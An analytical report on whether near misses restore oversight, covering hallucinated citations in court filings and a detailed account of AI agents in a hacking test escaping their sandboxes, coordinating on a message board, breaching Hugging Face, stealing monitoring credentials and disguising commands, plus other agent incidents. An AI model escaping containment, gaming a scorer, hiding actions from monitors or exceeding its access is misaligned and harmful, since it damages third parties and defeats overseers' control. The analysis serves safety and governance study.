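Models now invent fewer sources than they did in 2023, though progress has been uneven. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users. The early models got around 25% of their citations wrong, either by inventing a case or by putting the wrong case name on a real citation. The error rate fell to 1.23% for a model from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

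In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on a test of factual questions. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), this was the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

Models still often choose a wrong source when none fits. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked six language models to pick the ruling that a court had cited. In 1,670 questions, Demir removed the correct ruling and added "none of these" as an option. The models picked a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most of the six were cheap models, and Demir had them do little reasoning, so a lawyer using a top model might get much better results.

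### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known warning came from New York in 2023. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin of the business school HEC Paris, lawyers for a client suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT for research because they had limited access to a database of federal cases. Their filing relied on at least six nonexistent court decisions, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and contained invented quotations.

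Avianca's lawyers and the judge, Kevin Castel, challenged the cases. The lawyers who had cited the cases stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they had defended the invented decisions after others questioned them.

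Newspapers around the world covered the story. Willison (2025) recalls thinking that it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, an assumption he later called naive.

### How courts and the legal profession responded

Courts and professional bodies acted fairly quickly. In November 2023, Colorado suspended a lawyer who had found invented cases in his own filing, kept quiet about them and then falsely blamed an intern. In 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, under which lawyers who manage others must set clear policies on AI. The amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

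Individual judges wrote standing orders, which apply to every case they hear. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) counts more than 100 orders by American judges, some banning AI-written filings and others requiring people to disclose them. The rules vary from place to place. Denning found in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* that only one trial court district in North Carolina had adopted an order on AI. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked AI-written text but decided against it.

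Some states are still writing their rules more than three years after Mata. According to Demir, California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations and quotations.

The largest penalties have grown. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, over 20 times the fine in Mata. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from appearing before it for six months. Some judges have started to blame lawyers who worked on a case but did not make the error, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier quotes.

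Other courts have been lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to be careful, although a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of bad citations.

Several courts have said they would have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had admitted the problem at once. This gives lawyers a reason to report their own mistakes, though a weaker one than pilots have, because aviation's reporting system offers pilots protection from punishment.

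Law firms have also written rules, but lawyers do not always follow them. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee filed a brief with nonexistent quotations. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but did not correct his mistaken description of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

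### More than 2,300 cases

Charlotin counts cases in which a court has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. He had found 206 cases by July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 by May 17, 2026. The total was 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

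The monthly rate seems to have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, or about 154 a month, then 435 in the second quarter and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by November 23, or about 65 a month.

Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from his total leaves 944 from earlier years. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives a total of 712, apparently from around the end of 2025. If that date is right, he later found about a third more cases from that period. A similar increase would raise the count for the third quarter of 2026 from 376 to about 500, more than the first quarter's current total.

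Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, used the database to compare American cases in 2025 with those in the first seven months of 2026:

| | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| All American cases | 524 | 668 |
| People representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| Cases with a financial penalty | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
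| Cases referred for professional discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

People representing themselves account for about 60% of the cases in both years. Liu and colleagues point out that these litigants often don't know AI can invent cases and can't afford the commercial databases they would need to verify citations. Bar guidance does not apply to them, and they have no law licence that could be taken away.

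The share of cases with a penalty fell by about half, even as the largest penalties grew. Courts may have become more lenient about routine errors, but judges often decide on a penalty months after they discover the problem, so the 2026 share will probably rise.

The problem also occurs outside the United States. Zheng (2026) counted 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026 that flagged invented cases. In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 court cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented.

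Judges' own errors are rare in the database but more worrying, because judges are supposed to catch everyone else's. Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* discusses a Georgia divorce case in which the trial court adopted a lawyer's draft order, including its bogus citations. The invented law became part of a court's decision, so this was an actual failure rather than a near miss.

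Some lawyers have filed fake citations again after getting caught. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York lawyer who filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem, and told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. According to Masnick, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them. These cases don't show how common repeat offences are, because a lawyer who starts checking every citation after being caught once doesn't appear in the database again.

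### Consultants make the same mistake

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the government's system for penalising jobseekers who break benefit rules. The government had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. It also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

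Deloitte lost some money and was badly embarrassed, and every other consulting firm could read about it. Yet in June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that a publication by KPMG, one of Deloitte's main rivals, was full of AI hallucinations. Two reports can't show how consultants in general responded to the Deloitte case. But consultants have less reason than lawyers to expect that someone will check their sources, since no opposing party is looking for errors in their reports. If Rudge had not happened to know the subject, the invented publications might still be in Deloitte's report.

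### More errors or more use

The number of court cases can rise even as people become less likely to file an invented source. The figures in this example are invented:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with an invented source | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of those that a court notices | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 500 | 1,000 |

Recorded cases double even though each filing is half as likely to contain an invented source. The number of recorded cases would also rise if courts got better at noticing invented sources.

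Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 court documents through a program that detects AI-written text, and the share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that the number of federal lawsuits filed without a lawyer has nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular. If both figures held for all courts, AI-assisted filings would have increased about 36-fold.

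American hallucination cases grew faster than that. Langham counts 11 in 2023 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026, a yearly rate of about 1,170, or roughly 107 times the 2023 count. This would mean about three times as many cases per AI-assisted filing. But Charlotin began his database only in 2025, and if he missed two thirds of the cases from 2023, there was no increase per filing.

Estimates of AI use are also unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their method using filings from Charlotin's database and found signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints they examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022.

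The evidence for a falling error rate is better within 2026. Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters, though Charlotin's later additions could erase that drop. If they don't, and AI-assisted filings grew by 10% over the same period, cases per AI-assisted filing fell by about 26%.

A lower error rate per citation doesn't guarantee fewer bad filings. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document. If each citation has an independent 2% chance of being invented, a document with five citations has a 10% chance of containing at least one fake. If the rate falls to 1% but the document has 15 citations, the chance rises to 14%.

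### Better models or more careful people

Even a real fall in bad filings would not show that people had become more careful. Suppose 10% of AI drafts contain an invented source and lawyers catch 80% of those, so 2% of drafts reach court with one. If better models cut the 10% to 5%, and lawyers check less carefully and catch only 70%, the share reaching court still falls to 1.5%. Research on automation complacency would predict that kind of decline in checking.

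Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the recent decline, according to Robert. He also thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

Separating these explanations would take two kinds of data. The first is an error rate that doesn't depend on which errors judges notice. Researchers could estimate it by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings from several years and estimating which filings used AI. The second is a comparison of AI drafts with the versions people filed, which is needed to measure how much people check AI's work. AI companies and legal research services may hold many of the drafts, and court records contain the filings, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

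Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make American courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. These reports would give a more complete count of cases but would not show how many AI-assisted filings had no errors.

Automated checking could make the first study much less work. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in real briefs, an agent built on GPT-5 found 84% of them, although about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It was worst at spotting wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

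### Why the warnings did not stop the errors

People who expect near misses to restore oversight can point to a quick response. Within three years of Mata, judges had issued more than 100 orders and professional bodies had told lawyers to check AI output. Developers also produced models that invent fewer sources, which counts as correcting course if complaints about hallucinations helped cause the improvement. The harm has mostly stayed small.

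But the errors continued for years after everyone in the profession had reason to know about them. In June 2026, a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course wrote that ignorance was "no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

One likely reason is that very few people have had a near miss of their own. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers by October 2026, and the country has about 1.3 million lawyers, so fewer than one in 2,000 has appeared in the database. Most lawyers are therefore like the students studied by Bahner and colleagues, most of whom overlooked the first fault an alarm missed despite being told it might fail. The problem is worse for people representing themselves. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of federal civil cases, found that complaints with signs of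 AI drafting came disproportionately from people filing for the first time.

The penalties are also a weak incentive for most people. Suppose checking a brief takes $500 of a lawyer's time, and an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of getting them into trouble. Checking is then worth the money only if the trouble would cost more than $10,000. Vaquill found that when courts ordered lawyers to pay, the median amount was $3,000, so the fear of losing clients or a licence has to make up the difference. If better models reduce the risk to 1%, the trouble has to cost more than $50,000, and checking stops being worth the money for the lawyer, as it did for the user of the invoice agent.

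Cheaper checks would change this calculation more than larger fines would. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that let anyone compare AI's work with court records. If software cut the cost of a check from $500 to $5, checking would pay even at a 1% risk of trouble, as long as that trouble would cost more than $500.

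Tools that check citations are best at catching cases that don't exist, which are also the errors judges notice most easily. In 933 of the 2,203 cases that Demir found in a public tracker, somebody had cited a real authority for something it did not support. A person or a good automated checker has to read the decision to catch that kind of error. If models stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, courts will probably see fewer of the obvious fakes that remind lawyers to read what they cite.

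## The warnings before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and the company's response

OpenAI had at least three warnings in the seven weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By contrast, most lawyers who cite an invented case have never been caught doing it before. OpenAI has since published a dated account of what its staff saw and decided each time, which makes this the best-documented test of whether an AI developer acts on near misses.

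### What the agents were doing

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from each other. OpenAI had left out safeguards that it includes for customers, because refusals would have kept it from measuring the models' hacking ability.

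In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI identifies two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use in a more restricted form. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among them. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They left each other messages on a shared service for installing software, one of the few things they could reach from their sandboxes, and exploited weaknesses in it to get onto the internet.

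METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, investigated the incident with help from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

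The agents already knew how to produce the flags. They did all this to fool the automated scorer, which they thought would check whether each agent had found its flag honestly. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

### Three decisions to carry on

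The trouble started on May 12, while OpenAI was training new models. An agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on the software service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and saw that agents were getting online without permission. The activity continued through June.

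On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. The next day, responders found an account that no person had authorised and other signs that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed a password that all the agents had shared, and blocked the weakness that the agents had used. They also reported the weakness to the service's developer. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

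OpenAI's agents regained internet access at 00:06 GMT on July 8. They had a new message board by that afternoon, and three days later they had breached Hugging Face's systems.

### Why the warnings didn't stop the work

OpenAI writes that the leaders who decided how to respond on July 5 and 6 were not aware of the message board or its significance. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and other responders had connected it to ExploitGym only eight days before the decision. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) explains how this can happen when each team sees a different kind of problem. A researcher might see odd behaviour within one task, while a security tool flags a suspicious login and the people running the software service see a crash.

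The leaders, who didn't know about the message board, treated the takeover as a software fault and fixed that fault. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board too, but the agents still had tasks they couldn't solve and a shared service they could probe for new weaknesses. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so the repair may have looked sound for a day. Knight Capital's repair after its first trading loss was too narrow in the same way.

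The decision on June 27 is harder to explain, because those responders did know about the message board. OpenAI's report gives no reason for their advice. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. It may also have been unclear who could stop a run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about that, which suggests that not everyone knew.

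Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

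The Times had seen the emails, though the employees spoke anonymously. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. The emails are direct evidence of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and Hendrycks describe, but they don't show that the on-call staff felt it on June 27.

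Waiting also made the agents more dangerous. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by breaking out of their assigned limits. During one of the training runs that produced the main research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised messaging rose sharply. The agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 had been in training while the first board was running.

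A rising risk adds up quickly. Suppose a company lets ten hazardous events pass without fixing the cause. If each has a 1% chance of becoming a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. If the risk instead rises steadily from 1% for the first event to 10% for the last, the chance of at least one disaster is about 43%. These numbers are invented, but an agent rewarded for escaping will probably get better at it.

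### The week before OpenAI noticed

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe.

Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 p.m. on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and at 5:37 p.m. responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. During those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its agents on July 20 and disclosed the link publicly on July 21.

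It is unclear how soon OpenAI would have found out by itself. Its own tool raised the July 19 alert about its own network, so Hugging Face's announcement didn't trigger it. But investigators linked the alert to the breach partly by comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face, which had already discovered the theft. A victim with worse security might not have had anything to compare.

### What OpenAI changed

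OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the main research model, and it restricted access to its stored copies. It also paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, the first time it had paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

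The longer-term changes, as OpenAI described them on August 26, were these:

| | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring of models' written reasoning | Covered many training runs but not these tests | Required whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in this kind of training or in tests |
| A serious alert | On-call staff advised that the run could continue | Responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
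| Restarting after a fault | Tests resumed once the service was repaired | OpenAI is writing rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart |
| Route to the internet | A shared software service could reach it | Separate layers of controls block high-risk work from it |

The 30-minute rule is the most important of these changes because it reverses the default. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false, so a responder no longer has to convince others that stopping it is worth delaying the release.

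OpenAI's account of its motives is less clear. It told reporters on August 18 that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had shown how urgent they were. On August 26, it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its next model, Astra.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI was delaying Astra and that the model wasn't involved in the breach. OpenAI's safety policy already committed it to pause development of any model that posed a "Critical" hacking risk, as Astra did. The delay is therefore better evidence that a rule written in advance can work than that people learn from near misses. Companies can also withdraw such rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause training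 if its models became too powerful for it to control.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, came out on September 3, less than four weeks after the announcement. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution that the lack of observed failures in its tests did not show that the model would be reliable in other settings. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model is significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses. OpenAI has since held back at least one model, halting the release of GPT-6.1 by the end of September, as 杨 reports.

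OpenAI improved its safeguards and then released a model that would be harder to contain than one of the two that had escaped. Cotra told Axios that companies will lose if they only try to build better sandboxes, because their agents will be much more capable six months later and will still look for holes if they have the same motives. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that she wants developers, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards so that models no longer have those motives. OpenAI is working on this too, by training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

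### Whether an earlier alarm would have been enough

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This system uses AI models to review agents' written reasoning and their actions. The agents' reasoning would have given a monitor plenty to find. Some openly wrote that they were attacking a third party without permission, and others refused to take part because it was "clearly unethical".

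But OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to spot this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so testing them on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch other escapes. A better test would use a different kind of escape that the monitors' developers didn't know about.

OpenAI had already received an alarm on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and people traced it to the right test. An alarm one day before the breach would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The estimate therefore depends on the pause rule at least as much as on the monitors.

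Even with the rule, responders have little time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide. On July 11, the agents first stole information from a Hugging Face server, and 26 minutes later they shared its live passwords. Responders who took the full hour would have been too late to prevent the sharing, but they would have had time if the alarm had gone off a day earlier.

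False alarms could also weaken the rule. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI runs 50,000 agents a day and its monitors wrongly raise a severe alert for one in 5,000. Staff would get ten false alerts a day, or about 300 a month. If there is one real emergency a month, a responder who dismisses every alert will be right more than 99% of the time. The same problem leads programmers to approve a dangerous command after hundreds of harmless ones. It would help to record who dismissed each alert and why, and to have someone else recheck a sample.

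OpenAI eventually wants monitors that can shut down dangerous activity without waiting for a person. Removing that delay would also mean delegating another decision to an AI system, though a mistaken shutdown usually does much less harm than a missed attack.

### What METR could and couldn't investigate

OpenAI invited METR in while its investigation was still under way, which few companies would do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at its offices over three visits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

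But their investigation was about the agents, not the company. It mostly covered July 7 to 13, and the agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. METR therefore didn't check who knew about the message board in May and June or why the tests continued. OpenAI's account is the main evidence on those questions, and the company has an obvious interest in how that account reads. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its blog post from the same day it wrote "should have".

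Platformer says the attack on OpenAI's research computers is probably the part of the incident most relevant to an AI takeover, and that OpenAI has said little about it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also leaves out the instructions the company gave the agents. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the details of the attack.

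OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

Many of the agents' records ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), far more than three people could read in six days, so they had to rely on other AI agents for most of the analysis. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR caught the analysis agents making mistakes, including describing one agent's malicious behaviour too charitably. It found no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but could not rule this out.

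The investigators also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the records. All the cases they saw were small experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

In October 2026, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reported gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in place for its internal agents on July 21.

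### The three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the breach, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides.

Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to revoke it afterwards. All three suspect that the company punished them for speaking up about safety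 or for working with outsiders.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns and that it agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

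Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the evidence. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could make its remaining staff less willing to report problems, as the three researchers warned. Pilots who report an honest mistake to NASA know beforehand what protection the report gives them, but an OpenAI employee who wants to tell an evaluator about an alarming test may now be unsure which conversations are allowed. The company could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a list of what staff may share with approved evaluators and having somebody outside management decide disputes.

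The researchers also feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but that hasn't happened so far. On September 12, Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

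### Other developers' incidents

The closest parallels occurred in hacking tests that a contractor called Irregular ran for several developers. Meta told one of its models to hack an invented company, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Irregular had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic said the same mistake led to three cases in which its models hacked outside companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is writing new standards for safe testing.

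These models were attempting the kind of task they had been given, whereas OpenAI's agents had drifted far from theirs. But one contractor's mistake exposed two developers' models to the internet. If somebody had noticed the first case and quickly told everyone who used the contractor, the later cases might not have happened. Airlines learned the importance of sharing warnings in 1974, when United's warning about the mountain near Dulles never reached TWA.

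In July 2026, a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, went wrong when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the project's human administrator did not approve the code, and the institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes what the institute found when it replayed the scenario to look for causes. In this case, a person at an approval step stopped an agent. A maintainer expects to examine code from strangers, unlike a programmer who has to approve hundreds of routine commands.

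Replit responded quickly after its agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically. This is a good fix because it doesn't rely on the agent following instructions or on the customer noticing a dangerous command. But it was also easy, because Replit could protect its customers without making its agents less useful, whereas OpenAI had to delay research it considered vital.

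The industry has slowed a little. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both delaying some models or giving them to selected partners first, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The test in Britain is some evidence against that claim, though the institute had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking.

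### Models the companies have held back

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training. The New Voice of Ukraine reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* that staff also accused managers of putting the race to build better AI ahead of safety.

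OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If both companies keep profitable models from the public for a long time, that would be stronger evidence of restraint than Astra's four-week delay.

But keeping a model inside the company would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The model that did most of the damage escaped from a test, and OpenAI never planned to release it. Because no customers used it, the safeguards for customer use didn't apply. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that withholds a model but lets it write code and run experiments may face a greater risk, since fewer outsiders can see what goes wrong.

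### What each side can claim

OpenAI made its larger changes only after its agents had harmed another company and it had to explain itself in public. After July 20, it stopped using a valuable model, accepted delays to its research, and made it easier for staff to halt a run. Those who expect near misses to restore oversight can point to these changes, but the near misses in May and June hadn't led to any of them, and the repair in early July was too narrow. This resembles the history of automated trading, where firms made small repairs until somebody lost a lot of money.

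The breach was an accident for Hugging Face, but it is harder to call it a near miss for an AI takeover, because most of the steps Cotra describes were still missing. The agents had taken some steps that would be useful in a takeover, such as obtaining credentials for the monitoring tool, but they appear to have been pursuing test scores rather than power. The breach is better described as a precursor. It could still be what Cotra fears, the last clear warning, if later agents become much better at hiding.

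The case also partly supports the argument that people lose control one sensible step at a time. People at OpenAI let a test continue, repaired a service and kept to a schedule, but nobody decided to let agents attack other companies. They had also started tens of thousands of agents, too many for anyone to watch, and investigators later needed AI systems to work out what had happened. The loss of control was serious but temporary, because OpenAI could still turn the model off and did so within a week of discovering the breach.

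Pessimists best explain the period before the breach, when people saw the same problem repeatedly and carried on. This looks like the normalization of deviance, although seven weeks is very short compared with the years NASA spent accepting damaged seals. Poor communication explains at least as much, since a team can't get used to a fault it hasn't been told about.

However, one failure is weak evidence of how often OpenAI ignores warnings. Suppose each warning has an independent 50% chance of making the company stop and fix the cause. Three warnings in a row would still all fail 12.5% of the time, and the public would hear mostly about those cases. If OpenAI had stopped ten other runs after similar alerts, probably nobody outside the company would know.

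Outsiders could judge whether the new rule works if OpenAI published, every few months, how many severe alerts it received, how many led to a pause, how long each pause took to begin, and how often somebody refused to approve a restart. METR or another assessor could check the figures against the company's logs. The rule is working if responders keep pausing runs when a major release is only days away. If pauses become rare just before releases while alerts stay as common as before, OpenAI is probably putting its schedule first again.

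## Laws, investigations and incident reporting

In May 2026, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were leaving each other messages on a shared software service. Other developers didn't know, so they had no particular reason to look for the same problem in their own tests. A near miss can lead a whole industry to correct course only if other companies hear about it and someone can make them change. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report some AI incidents, but these laws mostly cover events that have already caused someone serious harm.

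### What developers have to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses.

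The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act. Developers who sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Yet developers only have to report data on near misses as background to a serious incident that did happen, when it is too late for the near misses to serve as a warning.

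It is less clear whether the EU rules cover a model that a company uses only internally. The code calls for developers to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duties in Article 55 begin only once a developer puts the model on the market.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

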